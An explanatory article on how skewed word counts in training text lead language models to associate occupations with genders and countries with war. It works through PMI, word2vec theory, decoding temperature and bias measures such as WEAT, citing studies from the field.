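# How language models learn gender and country stereotypes from word frequencies

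## What skewed word counts are and why they matter

A language model is the kind of computer program behind chatbots. It predicts text by assigning a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far. It learns these probabilities from an enormous amount of human writing, in which some words appear together far more often than others. For example, "scientist" appears near "he" more often than near "she", and some countries' names appear mostly in reports of war or hunger.

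Skewed word counts very likely have some effect on a model's output. A model that has mostly seen "he" after "scientist" has a statistical basis for making the next scientist it writes about a man. It is much less clear how much of what language models write about workers and countries can be explained by word frequencies. Some of it may come from how a model generalises, or from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and in those cases counting words in the training text will be misleading.

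### The basic terms

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates prediction with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the model picks one of these at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the opening and predicts again. Strictly speaking, it predicts *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are one token each, while the German "Trägheit" (inertia) takes three.

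A model learns from a body of text called a *corpus*. The articles of the English Wikipedia are one corpus, and they form part of many larger ones. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage of learning, the model predicts each next token in the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the text is "The professor said that" and the next word is "he". They warn that a model trained on many such sentences might learn to link professors only with male pronouns.

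Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it gets. Given a question, it may answer or just write more questions. *Post-training* is the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant, using example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards. For example, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 45 billion in post-training, which is less than one percent as many. Another 150 billion came in between, in stages that the developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), counts as part of building the base model. Post-training may still change the model a good deal, which can be checked by comparing a base model with its own post-trained version, as *Represented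 but misread* (2026) does for six models.

A language model represents each token with a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Words with similar neighbours tend to get similar embeddings. For example, "difficult" and "hard" both appear near "decision" and "steep hill", so their embeddings should be close together.

A *co-occurrence count* is how often two words appear together within a set stretch of text, such as a sentence or a run of three words. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) reports that "won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. A word's *skew* is the imbalance in its counts. In this text, "race" is skewed toward "won", even though most races have more losers than winners.

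Skewed word counts may lead a model to form an *association*, a tendency to treat one word as making another more likely, whether or not the link is true or relevant. An association can override what the text has already stated. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reports nine machine-written continuations of the opening "At the altar, the nurse and his partner" in which the nurse turns out to be a woman, despite the word "his". In one of them, the man had come in with appendicitis and the woman had nursed him through the recovery. Nine cases don't establish how common this is.

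### Rare words and skewed words

How often a word appears can affect a model, and so can how often it appears with particular other words. Complaints about "biased data" often don't distinguish between these two effects.

An invented example keeps them apart. Suppose a corpus names country A a million times, 20,000 of them in a sentence with "war", and names country B 2,000 times, 600 of them with "war". Country A has over thirty times as many war sentences. But "war" accompanies 2% of A's mentions and 30% of B's, so B's name is much the better predictor of "war", and B is the country one would expect the model to link with fighting. (Measures such as pointwise mutual information correct for overall frequency in roughly this way.)

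B is also rare in the corpus, with only 2,000 mentions. If all of them were about football and trade, the skew toward war would disappear, but the model would still have little text from which to learn about B. Adding more text about B would fix the rarity, but the skew would remain if that text were also war reporting.

In Gordon and Van Durme's web counts, phrases such as "his head" or "my head" appear 18.9 million times, and the same phrases with "gallbladder" about 17,000 times, though nearly everyone has one of each. Readers know this, but a program that uses word frequency to estimate prevalence would treat gallbladders as rare.

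Word counts can also be skewed by chance when the phrases being counted are rare. Ju, Ulrich and Williams (2024), in *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?*, counted how often words such as "male" or "female" directly modify the name of an occupation. "Salesperson" appears 823 times in the English Wikipedia, but only seven of those mentions include a gender word, and in all seven it is "female" or a similar word. On the discussion site Reddit, where they found 389 such phrases, 68% were female. Women make up 49% of salespeople in the American workforce.

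### Why counts in text differ from counts in the world

A skewed word count may not reflect a real skew in the world, because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme called this discrepancy *reporting bias*. In their web text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. The phrase "was late" appears fifteen times as often as "was on time".

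According to official figures, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 aeroplane crashes in 2006. Yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, 603,933 times against 269,158. That is about 7,000 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. The comparison is rough, since the web text isn't only about America or 2006, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

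Gordon and Van Durme trace the distortion to two habits. People leave out what their listeners already know, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as part of a "maxim of quantity", so they don't mention that a man they met has two legs. They also write about what interests them. Ordinary things can still be mentioned more often than unusual ones. "Brown hair" appears 594,997 times in the web text and "red hair" 382,989 times, but brown hair outnumbers red by far more in real life. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found a related pattern in Google Books and Wikipedia. On most measures, the colours in text matched people's judgments worst for things with one typical colour, whose colour writers have the least reason to mention.

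None of this work measured countries, but the findings seem to apply to them fairly directly. News reports cover coups but not quiet years, so if outsiders write about a country only when something goes wrong, negative words will appear with its name much more often than its history warrants.

For occupations, the obvious guess is that writers mention the unexpected gender. "Male nurse" is a familiar phrase because most nurses are women, and "male carpenter" sounds redundant. Ju and colleagues tested this guess, comparing it to the way people mention the colour of a blue banana and not of a yellow one. They used 119 billion words of Reddit and 3 billion of Wikipedia, and took the share of women in each job from US labour statistics. Some of their counts:

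| Occupation | Women among US workers | Reddit: male / female mentions | Wikipedia: male / female mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 88% | 24,441 / 11,889 | 349 / 480 |
| CEO | 29% | 4,397 / 9,846 | 27 / 289 |
| Hairdresser | 93% | 752 / 681 | 20 / 22 |
| Carpenter | 3.5% | 454 / 315 | 28 / 15 |

On Reddit, nurses and chief executives fit the guess that writers mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Carpenters don't fit it, because almost all of them are men and "male carpenter" is still more common than "female carpenter" on both Reddit and Wikipedia. Across all the jobs listed, the correlation between how uneven a job's gender split is and how often writers mention gender was close to zero (0.13 on Reddit, −0.12 on Wikipedia). On Reddit, writers used both "male" and "female" more often for jobs with a larger share of women, with a correlation of about 0.5. Ju and colleagues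 suggest that people treat women's jobs as more gendered and so mention either gender more often. On Wikipedia, the correlation with the share of women was weak, at 0.2 or less. Writers do state the unusual gender for some jobs, but this habit doesn't predict the counts for the rest.

The nurse row is also odd. A program that learned about nurses only from these Reddit phrases would estimate that two in three are men, the opposite of the association in the wedding story. This is probably because the phrases are scarce. Only 1.5% of Reddit's mentions of nurses carry such a gender word, so most of the evidence about nurses and gender has to come from pronouns, names and the surrounding text. Explaining a model's output by word counts therefore requires care about which words were counted.

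Researchers had repeatedly found that smaller models, such as GPT-2, exaggerate reporting bias. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, on the typical colours of objects. It concluded that very large models can overcome some of the bias that comes from words appearing side by side. These models are now old, and the study didn't test social stereotypes, but the result is an early sign that how often words appear side by side can't be the whole explanation.

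### Who gets written about

Text also over-represents some groups of people. On 20 June 2026, 435,186 of the English Wikipedia's 2,135,812 biographies were of women. That is 20.4%, up from 15.5% in October 2014, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteer editors who write missing articles about women. A biography repeats its subject's pronoun many times, so the shortage of women's biographies probably makes "she" less common near the names of professions that earn people a biography.

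Athletes account for a large part of the gender gap among recent generations. Of the living people born in the 1990s who have a biography, 24.5% are women, but the figure rises to 50.5% when athletes are excluded. The effect is much smaller for older generations. Among living people born in the 1940s, excluding athletes raises the share of women only from 19% to 23%. Editors' decisions also contribute to the gap. CITAP's *Ms. Categorized*, a summary from a research centre at the University of North Carolina, describes a study in which women's biographies were more likely than men's to be nominated for deletion.

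The gender gap in Wikipedia coverage has reversed in places. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a census of biology professors at American research universities, where women were 25% more likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography in 2024. But the census contains 3,721 men and 2,104 women, so men's biographies should still outnumber women's by about seven to five. A model learns from the biographies that exist, and those can stay skewed towards men even where women are more likely to have one. Whether to compare the model with an even split, the actual workforce or its training text is a separate choice.

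### Portrayals, jobs and loans

How much a skewed prediction matters depends on how people use it. Following earlier work on fairness, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of harm in *Language (Technology) is Power*. *Representational harm* arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. *Allocative harm* (they write "allocational") arises when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs.

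*Beyond the Prompt* (2025) reports tests in which six image generators drew every nurse as a woman. This is a representational harm because it leaves out the men who do the job. An example of allocative harm would be a screening program that ranks a woman below an equally qualified man for an engineering post.

Representational and allocative harm can each happen without the other. A story generator that makes all its nurses women produces a stereotype without denying anyone a job, and a screening program could mark down women's applications without producing a stereotyped sentence. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats representational harm as damaging in itself and as often contributing to allocative harm. That link is plausible, but for a long time researchers mostly assumed it. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocative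 harm as a motivation, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

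## From word counts to vectors and predictions

In an invented corpus, "scientist" occurs 700 times with "he" and 300 times with "she", while the ratio of "he" to "she" in the corpus as a whole is 60 to 40. A model trained on this text can pick up the skew both in the probabilities it gives to the next word, which is the simpler case, and in the numbers it uses to represent "scientist".

### Why training reproduces frequencies

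Suppose that all 1,000 passages look the same to the model, for example "The scientist said that", and that the next word is always "he" or "she". For each prediction, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gives "he" a probability of q, its average penalty (the *cross-entropy loss*) is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

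With natural logarithms, the average penalty is 0.693 if the model assigns "he" a probability of q = 0.5, and 0.765 if q = 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.611, when q = 0.7. If the model assigned "he" a probability of 1, the penalty would be infinite the first time "she" appeared. The model therefore does best by matching the *conditional frequency*, the share of cases in the text in which "he" follows, regardless of how many real scientists are men.

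Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, write the same objective for a whole corpus. They group the training examples by context, meaning everything that comes before the predicted word. The total penalty is then a sum over distinct contexts. Each term compares the model's prediction with the actual distribution of next words, weighted by the context's share of the text. A sufficiently flexible model would match all these distributions. A model with limited capacity can reduce the total penalty more by fitting common contexts than rare ones.

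Most long passages, however, occur only once, so each has exactly one next word, and a model could in principle memorise "he" in 700 places and "she" in 300. Its prediction in a new sentence depends on which earlier sentences it treats as similar. If "scientist" is the only useful clue, the best guess for the probability of "he" is still 0.70. If the sentence has already mentioned "her laboratory", the relevant frequency of "he" is probably close to zero.

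Zhao and Thrampoulidis also study what happens when training continues almost indefinitely. They assume that training can adjust the vector for each context freely, and that vectors have at least as many entries as there are words in the vocabulary. Under these assumptions, the directions of the vectors come to depend on which words ever follow each context, not on how often they do. This challenges a simple explanation based on frequency, but large language models don't meet the second assumption, because their vectors have far fewer entries than there are words in the vocabulary. Frequency could also still have an effect through the number of different contexts that "he" follows.

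### Correcting for how common a word is

"He" is more common than "she" throughout the invented corpus, so some of the 70% has nothing to do with scientists. Pointwise mutual information removes this part. For a word w and a neighbouring word c, it is

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ]

where P(w, c) is the probability of finding the two together. If we count only "he" and "she" as neighbours, the PMI of "scientist" with "he" is log(0.70/0.60), or 0.154, and with "she" it is log(0.30/0.40), or −0.288. The difference is about 0.44. In other words, the odds of "he" over "she" are about 1.56 times as high near "scientist" as in the corpus generally.

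Conditional probability and PMI can give opposite results. If "librarian" occurred 550 times with "he" and 450 times with "she", a model copying these frequencies would write "he" after it more often than "she". But 55% is less than the usual 60% for "he", so the difference in PMI would be −0.20, which indicates a female association.

The same arithmetic applies to the two invented countries. "War" accompanied 2% of A's mentions and 30% of B's, so its PMI is higher for B than for A by log 15, or 2.71.

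### How decoding can amplify a skew

What a model writes depends on its probabilities and on *decoding*, the step that uses them to pick a word. Decoding usually has a setting called *temperature*. In the formula from *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022), the program divides each word's score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescaling the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16.

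| Decoding setting | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77% | 23% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest word (*greedy* decoding) | 100% | 0% |

A model that matched its training text perfectly could therefore still amplify the text's stereotypes when run at a low temperature. Two other common settings exclude unlikely words. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most likely words, and *nucleus* sampling keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the model can still produce either pronoun after "scientist", but it would never produce "she" after a job where the split is 95 to 5 in favor of "he".

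There is some evidence of this effect in real systems. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that lower temperatures and *beam search*, which looks for a highly probable whole sentence, pushed translations toward whichever gender's pronouns were more common in the training text. Translations from German or French into English shifted toward male pronouns, while translations into German shifted toward female ones because "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you" and is therefore very common. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) likewise reports disproportionately high bias ratios for GPT-2 under greedy decoding.

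But the effect on longer texts is less predictable. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) compared decoding methods in three older models and found less bias with beam search and greedy decoding than with sampling on several measures, including one based on co-occurrence with gendered words. This may be partly because greedy text is short and repetitive, which leaves fewer opportunities for bias to appear. In samples from the first GPT model, greedy text averaged 11.4 words and had a vocabulary of 440 words, compared with 14.3 and 2,074 for nucleus sampling.

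Recent assistants also seem less sensitive to temperature than the table suggests. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Alibaba, gave its stories a female protagonist 78.6% of the time at temperature 1. If the model chose the gender once per story, with the same odds each time, a temperature of 0.5 should raise this to about 93%, and greedy decoding to 100%. The reported figures were 80.5% (with nucleus sampling as well) and 81.7%. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the more likely gender must differ between prompts. In most stories, the model probably gives one gender a probability close to 100%, so lowering the temperature has little effect.

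*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) also found that changing the temperature of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, shifted its pronoun choices only modestly. When no earlier pronoun had primed the model, its choices correlated less with cultural stereotypes at higher temperatures, as expected from added randomness. Decoding can therefore amplify stereotypes, but how much depends on how uncertain the model was in each case.

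### Word vectors as compressed counts

Skewed counts also shape the vectors a model uses to represent words. The theory is clearest for *word2vec*, a program that gives each word one fixed vector and was popular before today's language models. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed that its usual training method, *skip-gram with negative sampling*, approximates a table of counts without ever building one.

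The method trains vectors to distinguish real word pairs from fake ones. Real pairs are neighbouring words from the text, such as "scientist" and "he". For each real pair, the method makes k fake pairs by keeping the main word, here "scientist", and drawing the neighbour at random, with more common words more likely to be drawn. Every word has one vector for its appearances as the main word and another for its appearances as a neighbour. The larger the inner product of the two vectors in a pair (multiply matching entries and add up the results), the higher the probability the program assigns to the pair being real.

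In the invented corpus, the real text contains 700 pairs of "scientist" with "he". With one fake pair per real pair, chance would produce about 600, since "scientist" has 1,000 pairs and "he" makes up 60% of the neighbours. The best odds to give are therefore 700 to 600. The method treats the inner product as the logarithm of the odds, so its ideal value is log(700/600), or 0.154. This is exactly the PMI. With more fake pairs, the odds fall by a factor of k, which gives the general result:

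inner product of w and c = PMI(w, c) − log k

With k = 5, for example, the inner products of "scientist" with "he" and "she" both fall by 1.609, so their difference stays at 0.44.

All these values form a large table, with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Training in effect searches for two much smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of neighbour vectors, that multiply together to give the large one. Mathematicians call this *matrix factorisation*. It is "implicit" here because the program processes only individual pairs.

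The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table, and in practice they aren't. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the table would have about 36 billion cells. With k = 1, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the training objective by 31.4% when they had 100 numbers per word and by 7.4% when they had 1,000.

These errors tend to be larger for rare word pairs, because training gives more weight to pairs that occur often. When the text seldom names a country, training therefore does relatively little to correct errors in the estimate of its PMI with "war", even if that PMI is high.

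### Where an occupation falls on the gender direction

One can draw a line through the vectors for "he" and "she" and measure how far along it "scientist" lies. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) connected this position to word counts. They call the measure the *relational inner product association* and propose it as a replacement for WEAT, a common test that they argue overestimates bias.

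Let x be the vector for "he", y the vector for "she" and w the vector for an occupation. The derivation goes as follows:

1. The gender direction is x − y divided by its own length. The occupation's position is the inner product of w with this direction.
2. Assume that each word's neighbour vector is its main vector multiplied by some constant λ, the same for all words. Then the inner product of w with x − y equals 1/λ times its inner product with the difference between the two neighbour vectors.
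3. By Levy and Goldberg's result, the latter is PMI(w, x) − log k minus PMI(w, y) − log k. The log k terms cancel.
4. The remaining difference in PMI equals log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)], where p(w|x) is the probability of finding the occupation near "he", and p(w|y) the probability of finding it near "she".

Dividing by the length of x − y gives

position of w = log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)] / (λ × length of x − y)

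The denominator is the same for every occupation, so if the assumptions hold, occupations fall along the gender direction in order of their relative frequency near "he" and "she". For the invented scientist, the logarithm is again 0.44. The librarian, at −0.20, would lie on the female side despite appearing more often with "he".

The derivation requires vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly and a fixed ratio λ. Ethayarajh and colleagues express the length of x − y in terms of how often "he" and "she" co-occur, which introduces another constant, α. In their experiments, they set λ to 1, as earlier work suggested, and estimated α at −1.

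### Vectors that are more gendered than the text

The formula gives the position each word would have if its vector reflected only the counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared this with the actual positions in word2vec-style vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaging over ten pairs such as "he" and "she", "father" and "mother", and "John" and "Mary". Negative numbers are on the female side. The averages at the bottom ignore the signs.

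| Word or group | Expected from the counts | Actual vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| Housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| Doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| Architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words with a gender by definition, average | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 200 neutral words, average | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The stereotyped words became considerably more gendered on average, while the neutral words didn't change significantly. An error in λ or α would scale all the expected values by roughly the same factor, so it can't easily explain why only some groups changed.

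Another reason for caution is that the stereotyped words came from an earlier list of analogies that researchers had found in word vectors, such as "man is to woman as doctor is to nurse". Words chosen because their vectors were gendered may well show a larger effect than a new sample of occupations would.

In the word counts, "nurse" and "doctor" both lean slightly female, with similar scores of −0.190 and −0.135. The measure compares each word with the general frequency of male and female words, and most of Wikipedia's biographies are about men, so "doctor" could easily appear more often with "he" than with "she" and still get a negative score. In the vectors, "nurse" moved far to the female side and "doctor" moved toward the middle, so almost the entire contrast between them arose in training.

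Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to *second-order similarity*. Two words can end up close together because they often co-occur or, as in second-order similarity, because they appear near similar words. "Toronto" and "Melbourne" are close because both appear in the kinds of sentences that mention cities. "Nurse" may similarly move toward the female side because it shares neighbours with other words associated with women, even where its direct link with "she" is weak.

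A small invented example shows how compression can do this. Each of three words has two scores, one for how strongly it leans toward "she" and one for how often it appears with words about care. We then limit each word's vector to one number and find the best least-squares approximation to the table of scores.

| Word | "She" score before and after | Care score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Midwife | 1.00 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 1.10 |
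| Nanny | 1.00 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 1.10 |
| Nurse | 0.20 → 0.57 | 1.00 → 0.70 |

Care and "she" mostly go together in this table, so the single number represents both. "Nurse" scores high on care, so it gets a much higher "she" score than its own counts support, while the "she" scores of "midwife" and "nanny" fall slightly. Compression pulls words toward the common pattern, which strengthens some associations and weakens others.

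This could also explain why "doctor" moved in the male direction. If it shares many neighboring words with words that lean male, such as "surgeon" or "professor", compression should move it that way. But Ethayarajh and colleagues offer second-order similarity as an explanation and didn't test it by changing a word's neighbors. They also found that the error for any pair of words shrinks as the pair becomes more common, so some movements of individual words are probably due to chance.

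### Which patterns survive compression

Levy and Goldberg's theory didn't establish which patterns short vectors keep. Short vectors built to approximate the PMI table as closely as possible perform badly. PMI is minus infinity for words that never occur together and very negative for words that rarely do, so the approximation mostly fits these pairs, at the expense of more useful ones.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a better target by simplifying the word2vec objective until they could solve it exactly. In place of PMI, their table contains

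M(w, c) = [P(w, c) − P(w)P(c)] / ½[P(w, c) + P(w)P(c)]

For ordinary pairs, M is almost the same as PMI. In the invented example, "scientist" has an M of 0.154 with "he" and −0.286 with "she", and its PMI values are 0.154 and −0.288. But for words that never occur together, M is −2, while PMI is minus infinity.

Such a table is a sum of patterns, each of which assigns one number to every word in the vocabulary. The patterns are the table's *eigenvectors*, and the strength of each is its *eigenvalue*. If word vectors have 200 entries, training keeps the 200 strongest patterns. Each entry in a word's vector is the word's number in one of these patterns, multiplied by the square root of the pattern's strength. When training starts from small random vectors, it learns the patterns roughly one at a time, starting with the strongest.

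On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, vectors taken directly from M solved 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0% for word2vec and 8.4% for vectors from the plain PMI table. The strongest pattern corresponded to personal names such as "Scott" and "Jones", and the next ones to government and geography. The theory assumes that each word has the same vector as main word and as neighbour, and that word pairs are weighted in a particular way, but it seems to describe the actual word2vec program well.

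The difference between two vectors, such as "man" minus "woman", tends to combine a few strong patterns with a good deal of noise, so gender isn't simply one of these patterns. Karkada and colleagues found that as the vectors include more patterns, such a difference first becomes clearer, and then noise begins to obscure it.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why a shared direction exists. In the model, each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as masculine or feminine and royal or not royal. Each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. Their effects on the probabilities therefore multiply, so the logarithms add, and a word's PMI with any neighbour is a sum with one term per attribute.

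"King" and "queen" differ only in gender. When we subtract their PMI values with any third word, all the terms cancel except the one for gender. The same term remains for "man" and "woman". The two pairs therefore differ in the same way across the whole table, and their vectors differ by the same amount:

king − man + woman = queen

This holds exactly in the idealised model and approximately in Wikipedia. Korchinski and colleagues removed the direct evidence by setting the co-occurrences of pairs such as "king" and "queen" to zero, and accuracy on the corresponding analogies hardly fell, because the pattern involves the whole vocabulary. With twelve attributes there are 4,096 possible words and almost 17 million cells in the table, and removing every direct masculine–feminine pair changes only 4,096 of those cells.

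By the same logic, deleting every sentence that contains both "scientist" and "he" might do little to move "scientist" along the gender direction, as long as the other words that appear near it still lean male. This is an extrapolation, since Korchinski and colleagues removed pairs like "king" and "queen". Occupations don't fit neatly into their model because a word like "scientist" is neither masculine nor feminine by definition. Including them would require attributes that come in degrees.

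### How much applies to transformers

Modern language models are *transformers*, networks with many layers that use attention to combine information from different words. The argument about conditional frequencies applies to them directly, because they are trained to minimize the same prediction penalty. The proofs about vectors cover word2vec and similar methods, so their relevance to transformers depends on other evidence.

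The most direct evidence comes from *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which proved that early in training, the weights of a simplified transformer are combinations of three statistics of the text. These record which word directly follows which, which words are interchangeable because similar words precede them, and which words appear anywhere earlier in the passage. In a corpus of simple children's stories, for example, "happy" was interchangeable with "sad" and "excited", and "fish" had "pond" and "lake" in its context. Interchangeability is a form of second-order similarity, so transformers seem to have an equivalent of the mechanism that Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed.

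The proof covers a limited number of training steps from very small initial weights, and the simplified transformer lacks some standard components. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer version on the stories and compared its weights with the prediction, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. Even with a higher learning rate than the proof assumes, the scores were at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100.

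They also tested Pythia-1.4B, a full transformer with 1.4 billion parameters. Its internal representations matched the predicted statistics very closely at first and drifted away from them as training continued. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports a similar sequence for token embeddings, which first reflect what tends to come next and later take on other structure. Simple counts therefore appear to give a transformer its starting point, but a finished model has learned much more. The early patterns have only a small effect on the text the model produces at that stage.

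Finished models retain some traces of co-occurrence. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. From this they predicted that the vectors for the months should form a circle, and they found one in both word vectors and large language models. In the word vectors, the circle remained even after they removed all co-occurrences between months, because the months also co-occur with seasonal words like "ski" and "beach". The predictions also worked for years in history and for the positions of American states, which suggests that a place's vector can absorb information from the words that generally appear around its name.

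Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, had similar success with categories such as "bird" and "animal" in Google's Gemma 2B. They note that nobody has yet extended the theory to how transformers train.

None of these transformer studies covered occupations and gender, or countries and war. Stereotypes may plausibly follow the same rules as months and animals, since the theory doesn't depend on whether an association is useful or harmful. But the formula in which an occupation's position equals a constant times log [p(w|x) / p(w|y)] is still a conjecture for transformers.

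Context also makes it harder to predict a word's vector from corpus counts. Word2vec gives "scientist" one fixed vector, whereas a transformer computes a new one at every layer, using the words that came before. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues saw this with "May", which can be a month or a verb. When the prompt made clear that it was a month, the circle of months became rounder from layer to layer. If a text has already called a scientist "she", the vector for "scientist" may likewise end up very different from the one the counts would predict.

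## How associations are measured and how frequency distorts the measures

To find out whether word counts explain a model's stereotypes, researchers have to measure how strongly words such as "engineer" and "he" are associated. They can do this in the training text, the model's vectors or the model's output. The results often conflict, and some measures depend on how common a word is, even when the words around it are random.

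### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known measure of association for word vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is modeled on a psychological experiment called the Implicit Association Test. In that experiment, people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can, and they are much quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words than when insects are. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced WEAT, which replaces reaction times with the similarity of word vectors.

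WEAT measures similarity by the *cosine*, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the length of each. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a word w and two lists of attribute words, such as male words ("he", "brother", "son") and female words ("she", "sister", "daughter"), the association is

s(w) = average cosine of w with the male words − average cosine of w with the female words

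The test then compares two lists of target words, for example mathematics ("algebra", "geometry") and the arts ("poetry", "sculpture"):

effect size = (average s for mathematics − average s for the arts) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

The largest possible effect size is 2. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the test repeatedly reshuffles the target words into two new lists and counts how often the difference is larger than the original one.

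Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used word vectors from GloVe, a program similar to word2vec, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Names of flowers were closer than names of insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words (1.81), and mathematics words were more strongly associated with male words than arts words were (1.06). They warn against comparing these effect sizes with those from human studies, because the subjects here are words.

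They also scored 50 occupations individually, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in the United States.

### The difference in PMI

One can also skip the vectors and use the counts directly, by subtracting an occupation's PMI with male words from its PMI with female words. As in the derivation for word vectors, the occupation's own frequency cancels. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, write the result for "nurse" as

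PMI difference = log [ p(nurse | near female words) / p(nurse | near male words) ]

In the 2014 English Wikipedia, "nurse" is 3.73 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one. The measure is the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is 1.316.

Since almost all the words near "she" are something other than "nurse", the ratio of probabilities is nearly the same as the ratio of odds. This is convenient because odds ratios have a standard margin of error. The 95% interval is roughly

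PMI difference ± 1.96 × √(1/count with female words + 1/count with male words)

In the invented example, "scientist" appeared with "he" 700 times and "she" 300 times, a difference of 0.44 in the male direction. The margin is 0.14, so the odds of "he" are between 1.36 and 1.78 times as high as in the corpus generally. With counts of 70 and 30, the margin would be 0.43 and the range 1.01 to 2.39, which barely excludes 1, the value for no association. Real margins are probably wider, because the formula treats every co-occurrence as independent, but a single biography can repeat "she" dozens of times.

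For ordinary job titles, the choice of measure doesn't seem to matter much. On the same Wikipedia text, Valentini and colleagues found correlations with women's share of American jobs of 0.71 for both word2vec and GloVe and 0.69 for PMI. But PMI only registers words that appear near each other, so it misses second-order similarity. It also describes only the text, so it can't show whether a model trained on that text has exaggerated the skew.

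### Pronoun probabilities and sentence tests

With a language model, one can give it the start of a sentence and read off the probabilities of the next word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's report on GPT-3, used openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words. For pronouns, a simple score is the log-odds:

log [ P(he | opening) / P(she | opening) ]

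Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.30 and "she" 0.10 after "The engineer said that". The log-odds of "he" over "she" are log 3, or 1.10. Suppose it also gives them 0.24 and 0.12 after "The person said that". The log-odds are then 0.69 with no occupation mentioned, so "engineer" adds only 0.41. The other 0.69 is a *male default*, a shift toward male words that affects all occupations.

This correction can matter a lot. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) replaced the profession in its test sentence with "person", and the gap between "he" and "she" shrank only slightly, so most of the gap came from the model's default preference between the pronouns. GPT-3 also leaned male for occupations in general, and a raw score can't separate that from a specific association between detectives and men.

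Other tests check whether a stereotype leads to mistakes. In *coreference resolution*, a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias test contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", along with the same sentence with "she". The physician is the one with the clients in both. The bias score is

accuracy on stereotypical sentences − accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences

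Some WinoBias sentences are easier because grammar alone determines who the pronoun refers to. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" can't refer to the secretary.

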